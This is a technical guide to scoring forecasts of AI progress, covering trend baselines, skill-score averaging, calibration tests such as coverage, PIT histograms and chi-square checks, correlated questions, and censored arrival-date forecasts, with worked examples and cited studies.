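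Trend baselines are a better test, but they depend on which trend one extends. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that forecasts halfway between the old and new trends turned out too slow. Fitting only the faster period now builds hindsight into the baseline, while fitting the whole history makes it too easy to beat for anyone who noticed the acceleration. Scoring against both baselines, each fitted only to data available on the forecast date, shows how much the result depends on the choice.

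Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) provide a ready-made trend forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They kept only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored, and tested six ways to extrapolate benchmark scores on 38 models. Fitting an S-shaped curve directly to release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Extrapolating Elo ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of model answers, and then converting them to benchmark scores reduced the error to 9.5 points. They resampled the data 10,000 times to get distributions for the dates when models would reach given scores.

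For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues' method gave 66% on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench. The recorded best results for the end of 2025 were 82% and 1.13, though the RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks. They had warned that there are few frontier models and that most of their data predated reasoning models, which use much more computing when answering. Resampling old models measures uncertainty in the fitted curve but not the chance that a new training method changes it. Their paper appeared in February 2025, just after the AI Digest survey closed, so a baseline taken from it would use slightly more information than the survey's respondents had.

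A baseline can be too easy to beat because it is too wide. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) rejects a pool of all climate models as its reference because the pool includes the disagreement between models, so almost any forecast centered on the outcome would beat it. Using a pooled expert panel as the reference for individual AI forecasters could cause the same problem.

### Averaging over questions

A skill score divides a forecaster's score by the baseline's, or subtracts that ratio from 1, so that units cancel. The result can change a lot depending on whether you average over questions before or after dividing. Suppose a forecaster has a WIS of 8 on one question and 2 on another, and the baseline has 25 and 0.5. Averaging first gives a ratio of 0.39, much better than the baseline. Dividing first gives ratios of 0.32 and 4, which average 2.2, much worse than the baseline.

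Dividing each question's score by the baseline's before averaging gives very large weight to questions on which the baseline was close to the outcome. It also encourages forecasters to move their answers toward the baseline, because misses are penalized most when the baseline is accurate. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, identifies this weighting problem and also notes that a floor of zero on the grade removes the penalty for extra risk when a forecaster expects to do worse than the baseline. The grade also depends on how good the baseline is. One set of courier pay forecasts, typically off by 1.6%, averaged 84.7 against a no-change baseline and 6.0 against the company's own plan.

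Averaging scores before computing the skill score is the better default. Bosse and colleagues note that skill scores are still improper in the strict sense, though most users consider the problem minor. The questions averaged should have comparable scales, because otherwise those with the largest values still dominate. Cramer and colleagues excluded national forecasts from their averages for this reason, leaving only the 50 states.

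The scorer also has to decide what counts as one question. If a survey asks about one benchmark at four dates and another at one date, a plain average gives the first benchmark four times the weight of the second. Averaging within each benchmark first avoids this. Islam and Mohammed (2026) show in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* how much such a choice can matter. On the same business data, one forecasting method ranked 2nd of 19 for the market total and 23rd of 25 for individual customers.

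Standardizing compares each forecaster with the group instead of a baseline. For each question, the scorer subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the XPT's results in these units and puts the educated public 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Standardized scores do not show whether the group itself did well, and they change with its membership. If A and B are the only forecasters, their scores of 8.0 and 12.2 are two standard deviations apart, as any two different scores would be. Adding a third forecaster with a score of 100 shrinks that gap to 0.1 standard deviations.

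Such outliers do not distort ranks. Cramer and colleagues convert the rank $r$ of a forecast among $n$ competitors into $1 - (r-1)/(n-1)$, which is 1 for the best and 0 for the worst. However, a narrow loss and a disastrous one can count the same, which favors overconfidence. For example, a rival to a perfectly calibrated normal forecast might have the same center but a standard deviation 20% smaller. The rival's 90% intervals would contain only 81% of outcomes and its average CRPS would be 1% worse, but it would beat the calibrated forecast on 54% of questions. In the COVID-19 data, some overconfident models often ranked in the top quarter and often in the bottom quarter. The combined forecast had the best average score but ranked first less often than any other model.

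Forecasters often answer different questions, and one who picks easy questions will have a good average. Suppose one person has an average WIS of 10 on ten questions about a new benchmark, and another has an average of 4 on ten questions about a saturated benchmark. If the trend baseline averages 20 on the new benchmark and 4 on the saturated one, the first person halved the baseline's score despite having the worse average, while the second only matched the baseline.

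Pairwise comparison extends this to a whole group. For every pair of forecasters, the scorer takes the questions both answered and divides one forecaster's average score by the other's. A forecaster's relative score is the geometric mean of these ratios, rescaled so that the baseline gets 1. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* uses this method because average scores are lower in quiet periods of an epidemic, so forecasters who mostly covered those periods would otherwise look better.

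A model's relative weighted interval score (WIS) is a poor guide to its calibration. Among the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues compared, one had a relative WIS of 0.75, a quarter better than the baseline, but its 95% intervals contained only 52% of the outcomes.

Pairwise comparison also becomes unreliable when forecasters share few questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, instead estimated how hard each question in their benchmark of AI forecasters was and adjusted scores accordingly. They ranked superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, ahead of GPT-4.5, with adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101. But the superforecasters answered in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so the two shared no questions and the comparison depends entirely on other models. Neither method can correct for people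 who answer only the questions they have special knowledge about, so a scorer should also publish the number of questions each pair shares and the scores on the questions that everyone answered.

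## Testing calibration with coverage and related checks

A forecaster can beat the baseline and every rival and still state percentages that nobody should take at face value. To check the percentages, a scorer counts where the outcomes landed relative to the stated quantiles. Suppose A and B went on to forecast ten benchmarks a year for four years, always at the same five quantile levels, and all 40 outcomes are now known. Most of the checks need only these invented counts:

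| Where the outcome landed | Expected if calibrated | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5th to 25th | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 25th to 50th | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 50th to 75th | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 75th to 95th | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Above the 95th | 2 | 3 | 10 |

### Coverage and hit rates

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals at a given level. A's 90% intervals contain 36 of the 40 outcomes, or 90%, and B's contain 30, or 75%. Coverage of the 50% intervals is 52.5% for A and 35% for B. Checking every level a forecaster stated is useful because someone can be right about the middle of the distribution and badly wrong about the tails.

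B's coverage suggests that B should state wider intervals. The hit rate of each quantile, meaning the share of outcomes at or below it, points to a different fault:

| Quantile | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's hit rate | 2.5% | 17.5% | 40% | 70% | 92.5% |
| B's hit rate | 0% | 5% | 17.5% | 40% | 75% |

All of B's hit rates are too low, and all ten misses are above the interval. B keeps underestimating progress, so B should move the whole forecast up and has no reason to lower the bottom end.

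One-sided misses are common in other fields. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compared models of national birth rates and found that actual fertility was above NeuralTFR's intervals more often than below them, while the opposite was true for BayesTFR. A scorer needs a fair number of misses before drawing conclusions from their direction, though, because a calibrated forecaster with four misses will have all four on the same side one time in eight.

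Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) give two summary numbers in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. To measure overconfidence, they divide the number of outcomes outside the outermost quantiles by the number expected there. The ratio is 4/4 = 1.0 for A and 10/4 = 2.5 for B, and a ratio above 1 suggests overconfidence. To measure bias, they take the distance between the median's hit rate and 50%, which is 10 percentage points for A and 32.5 for B. They drop the sign of this distance, but a scorer of AI forecasts should keep it because the direction of the bias is the interesting part.

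### PIT values

A forecast's probability integral transform (PIT) value is the percentile at which the outcome landed. When A's first benchmark came out at 70, the PIT value was about 0.82. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values over many questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

The table gives the share of outcomes that would land in each part of a normal forecast with a particular fault.

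| Forecast | Below 5th | 5th–25th | 25th–50th | 50th–75th | 75th–95th | Above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 5% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Half the right width | 21% | 16% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 21% |
| Twice the right width | 0% | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 0% |
| One standard deviation too low | 0% | 4% | 11% | 21% | 37% | 26% |

A histogram of these shares should plot each one divided by its calibrated share, since the six parts are not equally likely. Overconfident forecasts then produce a U shape, underconfident forecasts produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are too low produce bars that rise from left to right. B's record looks like the bottom row.

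A U shape can also come from opposite biases on different questions. If a forecaster is one standard deviation too low on half of the questions and one too high on the other half, the two sloped histograms combine into a symmetrical U, and 90% intervals contain only 74% of the outcomes. Someone who underestimates benchmark scores and overestimates AI revenue would look simply overconfident, so it helps to draw a separate histogram for each type of question.

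If a forecaster gave 100 as both the 75th and the 95th percentile and the model got every problem right, the PIT value could be any percentile in the range that shares the value 100. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* describes the standard treatment, which is to draw the PIT value at random from that range.

With only five quantiles, the exact PIT value also depends on the curve the scorer draws between them. Rongen and colleagues tested two kinds of curve on 17 studies in which experts had stated five quantiles. They removed the 25th and 75th percentiles and tried to recover them from the other three, first with straight lines and then with a flexible smooth curve called the Metalog. Neither recovered them well. In about 20% of cases, the expert had put the removed quantile exactly halfway between its neighbors.

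A flat histogram also doesn't prove that forecasts are good. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives an example with three possible outcomes (low, middle and high) and a forecaster who makes three different forecasts equally often.

| Stated chances (low, middle, high) | Actual chances |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
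| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Every row is miscalibrated, but the errors cancel when the rows are averaged. For instance, the lowest quarter of the PIT scale contains 25% of the outcomes in the top row, 10% in the middle row and 40% in the bottom row, for an average of 25%.

*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) found a similar pattern in hurricane forecasts. Its 90% intervals for wind speed contained 91.7% of outcomes overall, but coverage fell below 90% for every method tested on storms that strengthened rapidly. During Hurricane Otis, the intervals missed the largest changes but contained most of the others. Anyone who wants forecasts of AI progress mainly for the sudden jumps should check coverage separately for the years with jumps, though even a calibrated forecaster will do worse on questions picked because the outcome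 was surprising.

### Turning the counts into a test

Rongen and colleagues work with the Classical Model, a method for weighting experts by how well they do on questions with known answers. Its standard test compares the share $s_i$ of outcomes in each part of the forecast with the expected share $p_i$:

$$2n\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

For a calibrated forecaster with many independent questions, this number follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are parts. A's 40 questions give 2.2 on five degrees of freedom, and a calibrated forecaster would score at least that high about 80% of the time. B's give 33.5, and a calibrated forecaster would score at least that high about three times in a million.

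They compared this test with four others on 6,864 estimates by 530 experts from 49 studies. The other four need a full curve through each expert's quantiles, so they ran each test twice, once with straight lines and once with the Metalog. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed distribution of PIT values and a flat one. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps, and the Anderson–Darling test does the same with extra weight near 0 and 1. The fourth uses a version of the CRPS.

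| Experts who passed at the 5% level | Straight lines | Metalog |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on the counts | 27% | 27% |
| Rescaled CRPS | 32% | 18% |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 17% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 48% |

Most of these experts were overconfident, yet many of them passed the tests that give little weight to the tails. The same experts pass the Anderson–Darling test 46% or 17% of the time, depending on the assumed curve. Rongen and colleagues recommend the chi-square test as the default, and the case for it is strong for stated quantiles because it needs no assumed curve.

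They also simulated four experts, one calibrated, one overconfident, one underconfident and one who always overestimated, drawing between 5 and 50 outcomes 10,000 times. The CRPS test failed to notice the expert who overestimated, and it rewarded the underconfident one. Their abstract concludes that the CRPS "overlooks important biases", which sounds alarming for a score that forecasters use everywhere. But they tested a rescaled version, which converts each outcome to its PIT value $v$ and then computes the CRPS of a flat distribution from 0 to 1. That works out as

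$$\int_0^v x^2\,dx + \int_v^1 (1-x)^2\,dx = \left(v - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac1{12}.$$

The result depends only on how far the outcome landed from the forecaster's median, measured in percentiles. An outcome at the 20th percentile counts the same as one at the 80th, so the test cannot detect when all the misses are on one side. The best possible result comes from intervals so wide that every outcome lands near the median. Rongen and colleagues say that this version is not a proper score. The ordinary CRPS penalizes both faults, although *Verification*, a textbook chapter on forecast evaluation, warns that scores in general can hide the direction of a bias.

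### Reliability diagrams and splitting a score

Coverage measures calibration on average across all of a forecaster's forecasts. *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles* (Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) calls this unconditional calibration and contrasts it with a stronger, conditional kind, in which the stated quantile is right whatever its value. A quantile reliability diagram tests conditional calibration at one quantile level at a time.

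A quantile reliability plot for the 75th percentile groups the forecaster's 75th percentiles by size. For each group, it plots the value that 75% of the outcomes fell at or below against the stated value. According to Bentzien's *Quantile Reliability Plot*, a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points above it mean that outcomes ran higher than stated. Questions in different units need a common scale before grouping, such as the gain in log-odds since the forecast date.

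The result depends on how the forecasts are grouped, so Gneiting and Resin use an algorithm to form the groups. The algorithm moves from the lowest forecast to the highest and merges neighboring groups whenever the observed quantile falls from one to the next. This gives the best-fitting curve that never goes down.

The same fitted curve splits an average score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

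Uncertainty is the score of the best single value stated for every question. Discrimination is how much the forecasts improve on that single value once someone has corrected them with the fitted curve. Miscalibration is how much the correction improves the forecasts. Take a forecaster's medians on six benchmarks:

| Stated median | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 80 |

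The absolute errors add up to 60. The best straight-line correction adds 10 to every forecast, which reduces the total error to 10. Forecasting 52.5 every time gives a total error of 80. Miscalibration is therefore 60 − 10 = 50, discrimination is 80 − 10 = 70, and 50 − 70 + 80 = 60, the original total. This forecaster ranks the benchmarks very well, and most of the error comes from consistently forecasting 10 points too low.

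Six questions are far too few for the flexible curve. The outcomes rise from left to right, so a curve that only has to keep rising fits all six exactly, which raises miscalibration to 60 and discrimination to 80. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, prefer a straight line partly because the flexible curve tends to overfit. A typical AI forecasting record has only a few dozen questions, too few to fit anything more flexible than a straight line.

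Dimitriadis and Puke also show that a calibration test can be badly misleading on its own. They scored daily forecasts from 2008 to the start of 2022 of the 1% quantile of returns on a US stock index future, which is the loss that only one day in a hundred should exceed. They compared HAR, a model that uses trading data from within each day, with a standard volatility model called GARCH and with historical simulation, which takes the 1% quantile of returns over the previous 250 trading days.

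| Model | Score (lower is better) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

Only the model with the worst score passed. Bank regulators rely on tests of this kind, and Dimitriadis and Puke point out that regulators could reject the best forecasts and accept ones that are slow to react to a crisis. A forecaster who always gives the spread of past yearly gains in benchmark scores as the forecast could pass for the same reason.

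### How many questions it takes

A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals and ten independent questions hits seven or fewer about 7% of the time:

$$1 - \left(0.9^{10} + 10 \times 0.9^9 \times 0.1 + 45 \times 0.9^8 \times 0.1^2\right) = 0.07.$$

Seven hits in ten are not enough to show overconfidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 35% to 93%. Eight hits are also weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster whose intervals contain only 70% of outcomes in the long run would get eight or more 38% of the time.

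For larger samples, the table gives a cutoff number of hits and the chance that an overconfident forecaster scores at or below it and is caught. A calibrated forecaster scores at or below the cutoff less than 5% of the time.

| Independent questions | Hits that suggest overconfidence | Caught if true coverage is 80% | Caught if true coverage is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or fewer | 12% | 35% |
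| 20 | 15 or fewer | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 40 or fewer | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer | 87% | over 99% |

Rongen and colleagues mention an earlier finding that ten questions are enough to pick a calibrated expert over an overconfident one. That holds when the overconfidence is large, as it often is. Coding Horror's *How Good an Estimator Are You?* describes a quiz that Steve McConnell, who writes about software projects, gives in his courses. It asks for ten 90% intervals on facts like the weight of the heaviest blue whale. On average, 2.8 of a participant's intervals contained the true value. Only 2% of participants got eight or more right, while 93% of calibrated people would be expected to.

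AI forecasters often have fewer resolved outcomes to check against. *AI forecasting two years in* called two sets of forecasts "well-calibrated" based on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. If the outcomes were independent, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only half of all outcomes would still capture both a quarter of the time.

In a large survey, very high or low coverage by individual forecasters can be mostly luck. If 200 perfectly calibrated people gave 90% intervals for the same ten independent questions, about 70 would capture the true value on all ten, and about 14 would capture it on seven or fewer.

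Checking medians can reveal miscalibration sooner than checking wide intervals. If the questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster sees nine or more of ten outcomes above their medians only about 1% of the time, so a persistent tendency to predict progress that is too slow or too fast shows up early.

### Correlated questions

A forecaster's errors on different AI benchmarks usually aren't independent. A better training method raises scores in mathematics, coding and science together, and a forecaster who didn't expect it misses on all of them. A person's outlook also links their answers, because someone who expects fast progress will tend to give high forecasts for every benchmark.

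If every pair of $n$ questions has correlation $\rho$ between their hits, the hit rate is as uncertain as it would be with only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Suppose a forecaster's errors on five benchmarks in one year have a correlation of 0.8. If the errors are normally distributed, the misses of the 90% intervals then have a correlation of about 0.44, and the five questions are worth 1.8. For whether the outcome lands above the median, the correlation is 0.59 and the five are worth 1.5. With errors correlated at 0.95, five medians are worth 1.2. Adding benchmarks hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds $1/\rho$. At 0.44, a hundred benchmarks in the same year are worth at most 2.3 independent ones.

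B's record shows how much this can matter. If the 40 questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have ten or more misses about once in 200 tries. But suppose all ten of B's misses came in the same year, when every benchmark jumped. In the extreme case where each year's questions are all hits or all misses, a calibrated forecaster would miss every question in at least one of four years 34% of the time, so B's ten misses would be unremarkable.

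The remedy is to treat each year as a single unit, as meteorologists do with each storm. The cyclone study held out and resampled whole storms because readings from one storm depend on one another. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) resampled blocks of days. For one method at a lead time of 120 hours, it reports coverage of 88.5% with a 95% interval from 88.0% to 89.1%, a precision that three years of daily weather data can support.

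For AI forecasts, a scorer can draw years at random with replacement, keep all the questions from each drawn year together, and recompute coverage many times. For B's four years, this gives a 95% interval from 25% to 100%. Treating the 40 questions as independent gives 59% to 87%, which wrongly seems to rule out 90% coverage. Four years are too few for the method to be accurate, but the wide interval correctly reflects how little is known.

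Outcomes can be dependent within a family of benchmarks as well as within a year. Several mathematics benchmarks form a family, and so do several deadlines for the same benchmark, because a jump in 2022 also raises the outcomes for 2023 and 2024. A sensible report gives coverage by year and by family, and bases its uncertainty on whichever grouping has fewer clusters. Econometricians have a formal test for the same problem, which Dimitriadis and Puke trace to a 1998 paper by Christoffersen. The test checks whether misses come in runs as well as whether there are too many.

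Correlation also makes it easier to win by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of forecasting 2025 US politics from 2023, when the presidential election looked like a coin toss. A forecaster who commits to one winner gets many later questions right or wrong together. Their average score under a proper rule would be worse, but their chance of finishing first in a large field goes up. Someone who bets on a single story about AI progress across ten benchmarks is taking the same gamble, and we should expect to find such forecasters at the top of a one-year leaderboard.

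### Language models on 1,000 questions

Few people will answer enough independent questions for a precise test, but language models can answer a thousand in an afternoon. Qin and Andriushchenko tested models on QuantSightBench and found that every model's 90% intervals were too narrow. The questions covered outcomes from September 2025 to January 2026, such as the year's silver shortage and the size of a climate finance pledge. The models could search about 320,000 articles published between January and August 2025.

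The evidence that the models were overconfident is strong. Even if correlation made the 1,000 questions only as informative as 100 independent ones, a calibrated forecaster would have coverage as low as the best model's 79.1% less than once in a thousand tries. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 were separated by only seven questions.

Several of the detailed results bear on how to test anyone's intervals:

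- Coverage fell as the answer got larger. Most models contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, and fewer than 65% of those above 100,000. Compute and revenue are very large numbers, so overall coverage may flatter a forecaster on exactly those questions.
- Asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the three models tested fell short at every level, and by more at the higher levels. They widened their intervals, but not enough.
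- Leaving the level out of the instructions made things worse. GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%.
- Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model searched once and 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko put this down to harder questions prompting more searches.

Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% when it reasoned for longer, and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors, so these figures will soon be out of date. The questions were about general news, such as silver and air crashes, so a model's coverage on them is only indirect evidence about its intervals for AI progress.

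### A check that needs no outcomes

Surveys of human forecasters tend to be the reverse, with hundreds of people and a handful of questions, most of which won't resolve for years. Some overconfidence is visible even before they resolve. Suppose five people give these 90% intervals for the same benchmark score: 10–20, 15–40, 35–60, 55–80 and 70–95. No score lies inside more than two of them, so at most 40% of the group can be right.

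A group's coverage on a question can be no higher than the largest share of its members' intervals that contain the same value. To find this ceiling, a scorer can sort all the endpoints and move up through them, adding one to a count at each lower end and subtracting one at each upper end. The ceiling is the highest count divided by the number of people.

The ceiling for a question is the largest share of the forecasters' 90% intervals that could contain the same outcome. A low ceiling on one question doesn't show that anyone is miscalibrated, because calibrated forecasters miss one time in ten and could all miss on the same question. But if the group's intervals are calibrated on average, the average ceiling over many questions must be at least 90%. A similar limit applies to pairs of forecasters. When two intervals don't overlap, at least one of them misses. Two calibrated forecasters each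 miss on 10% of questions, so their intervals can be disjoint on at most 20%.

The check can reveal overconfidence in a group but can't rule it out. If everyone gives the same narrow interval, the ceiling is 100% even though every interval may miss the true value. The check also doesn't show which members are overconfident. It requires that people answered the same question with the same information, so a scorer should first remove answers in the wrong units and compare only people who answered at about the same time.

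In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), security researcher Nicholas Carlini posted about 30 questions and asked readers to answer as many as they liked. Half of the questions asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to email people each January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions had held up. In 2025, before the first of those reviews, he argued from the ranges that his readers were overconfident. Most answers were still unknown, so his argument had to rest on the intervals themselves. When people are each 90% sure of incompatible ranges, that is good evidence of overconfidence. The evidence covers only readers who chose to take part and chose their questions, and it doesn't show how far below 90% their coverage will end up.

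Some people doubt that narrow intervals show a mistake in what forecasters believe. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on LessWrong, discusses the idea that people trade accuracy for informativeness. Asked when they will arrive for dinner, they say "5:30ish" and not "between 5 and 8". One response there is that everyday ranges are probably closer to 50% intervals, and that a researcher who asks for 90% is only asking people to widen them. If so, Carlini's readers may have had sensible beliefs but reported them at the wrong level. A scorer still has to treat the intervals as 90% intervals, because anyone using them would read them that way. The explanation suggests it would be better to ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles one at a time, so that the forecaster has to think about how often the outcome would land beyond each.

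## Scoring forecasts of arrival dates

Coverage, PIT values and the WIS all need an outcome for every question, and a question about a date may not have one for decades. A question whose event hasn't happened by scoring day is called censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that those patients lived at least that long, but a score can use that kind of partial information.

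### "Never" and conditional dates

The cumulative curve of a forecast for a benchmark score rises to 100%, but the curve for a date rises only to the probability that the event ever happens. If someone gives a milestone a 40% chance of ever happening, the curve never reaches 50%, so the forecast has no median date. It has no average date either. Surveys that ask only for years don't record the probability that the event never happens. Fitting a standard curve, such as a gamma distribution, to those years sets that probability to zero, because the curve always reaches 100%, even though the forecaster didn't say the event was certain to happen.

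An open-ended last category solves most of the problem of scoring forecasts for events that may never happen. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) concerns a set of mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Its forecast gives a 26.5% probability to dates before 2030 and 7.3% to everything after January 2070, with a median of December 2035. The 7.3% covers both a solution in 2080 and no solution ever, which scorers won't have to tell apart before 2070.

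LEAP's AGI question asks for the two parts separately, and the median expert's overall chance by any year is 80% of the conditional one.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming it arrives before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between these points puts the overall forecast's 25th percentile at about 2042, its median at about 2057 and its 75th percentile at about 2091. It has no 95th percentile before 2100. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI would therefore put it about seven years too early, and entering the conditional quantiles into the WIS would mean scoring a forecast that the experts didn't make.

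Each person's answers should be multiplied together before any averaging across people. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own answers gives 50%, 16% and 54%, with a median of 50%. The table above has this weakness because it combines published medians.

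The question also resolves on a vote. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A forecast of a vote can differ a lot from a forecast of the thing voted on. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example about LEAP's question on rapid AI progress. Someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would recognize it 90% of the time and would wrongly report it 20% of the time. That person should give a vote for "rapid" a probability of

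$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

For AGI, a panel that is slow to agree would delay the resolution date, so a forecaster could be right about the technology and still score badly. The Institute defends using a vote because it gives the forecasts something to be scored against, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress was. That is a good reason to include such questions, and titotal accepts it but would also ask experts directly what they believe. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) went further, with a question on whether one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

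A scorer will need the exact question text. The Institute's post defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote to the same post instead defines it as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. The footnote requires higher performance but on fewer tasks, and the dates when the two definitions are met could be years apart.

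### Early arrivals make good forecasters look slow

The most common mistake in scoring dates is to look only at the milestones that have already happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a median of five years, and is right. The waiting times are exponential, which means that a milestone that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen in any coming month. After two years the share that has arrived is

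$$1 - 2^{-2/5} = 24\%.$$

All 24 milestones arrived before the five-year median, after just under one year on average, so the forecaster seems to have predicted arrivals four years too late. The forecaster also looks overconfident. Each 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 21.6 years, but about five milestones arrived before 0.4 years, so the intervals contain only 79% of the known outcomes.

The distortion fades slowly. After ten years, 50 of the 75 milestones that have arrived (67%) came before the median. After twenty years, 50 of the 94 that have arrived (53%) did.

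A bad forecaster can look almost perfectly calibrated on the same evidence. Someone who gave all 100 milestones a median of one year, a fifth of the correct value, would find that 13 of the 24 arrivals came before the median and 11 after it. This result is misleading because the sample leaves out the 76 milestones that had not arrived, all of which were already later than that median.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general version of this problem. The public judges forecasts mostly after a disaster, and if only disasters count, the best strategy is always to predict one. Its examples include the Italian seismologists who went on trial for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster always knew the center of the distribution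 that the outcome came from, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to that center every time. Over 10,000 outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

Early arrivals are the extreme outcomes of date forecasting. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what was forecast, never by what happened. A scorer may look separately at the milestones that a forecaster thought had at least an even chance of happening by now, but not at the milestones that did happen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that scoring the two kinds of outcome side by side doesn't help, because splitting the cases by outcome already creates the bias.

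### A CRPS that stops at today

A censored question has no known date, but it has a known answer for every date in the past. If a milestone hasn't happened by the end of 2026, then it hadn't happened by the end of 2025 either, and a forecast that gave it a 30% chance of happening by then can receive a Brier score. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so one can simply stop adding at today:

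$$\int_{s}^{c} \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}(T \le t)\big)^2\,dt,$$

where $s$ is the day of the forecast, $c$ is the scoring date, $T$ is the date of the event and $F(t)$ is the stated probability that it happens by $t$. The result is in years, and lower is better. In practice:

1. Fix the scoring date in advance, for example at the end of each calendar year. A scorer who sits down the week after a famous result has let the outcome choose the date.
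2. List every date question the forecaster answered, whether or not it has resolved.
3. Turn conditional forecasts into overall ones.
4. For each past month, take the stated probability that the event would have happened by then, subtract 1 if it had and 0 if it hadn't, and square the result.
5. Average over the months and multiply by the number of years since the forecast.

The score is proper because each Brier score is proper and the stopping date doesn't depend on the outcome. "Never" needs no special treatment because it counts as a date later than today.

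A quick way to compute a cut-off WIS for a quantile forecast is to replace every date after the scoring date, in both the forecast and the outcome, with the scoring date. Suppose a forecaster's five quantiles are the starts of 2026, 2029, 2032, 2037 and 2050, and the scoring date is the start of 2028. The first quantile stays at 2026 and the other four become 2028. If the event hasn't happened, the outcome also becomes 2028, and the only loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 at the 5th percentile, which gives a WIS of 0.04 years. If the event happened at the start of 2027, the five losses add up to 1.6 and the WIS is 0.64 years.

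An equally simple check of calibration is to add up the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each event having happened by now and compare the total with the number of events that have happened. The table applies both tools to the 100 milestones with a true median of five years.

| Stated median | Arrivals the forecaster expected in two years | Actual arrivals | Expected cut-off CRPS after 2 years | After 10 years |
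|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (right) | 24 | 24 | 0.21 | 2.03 |
| 1 year | 75 | 24 | 0.47 | 3.73 |
| 25 years | 5 | 24 | 0.24 | 3.34 |

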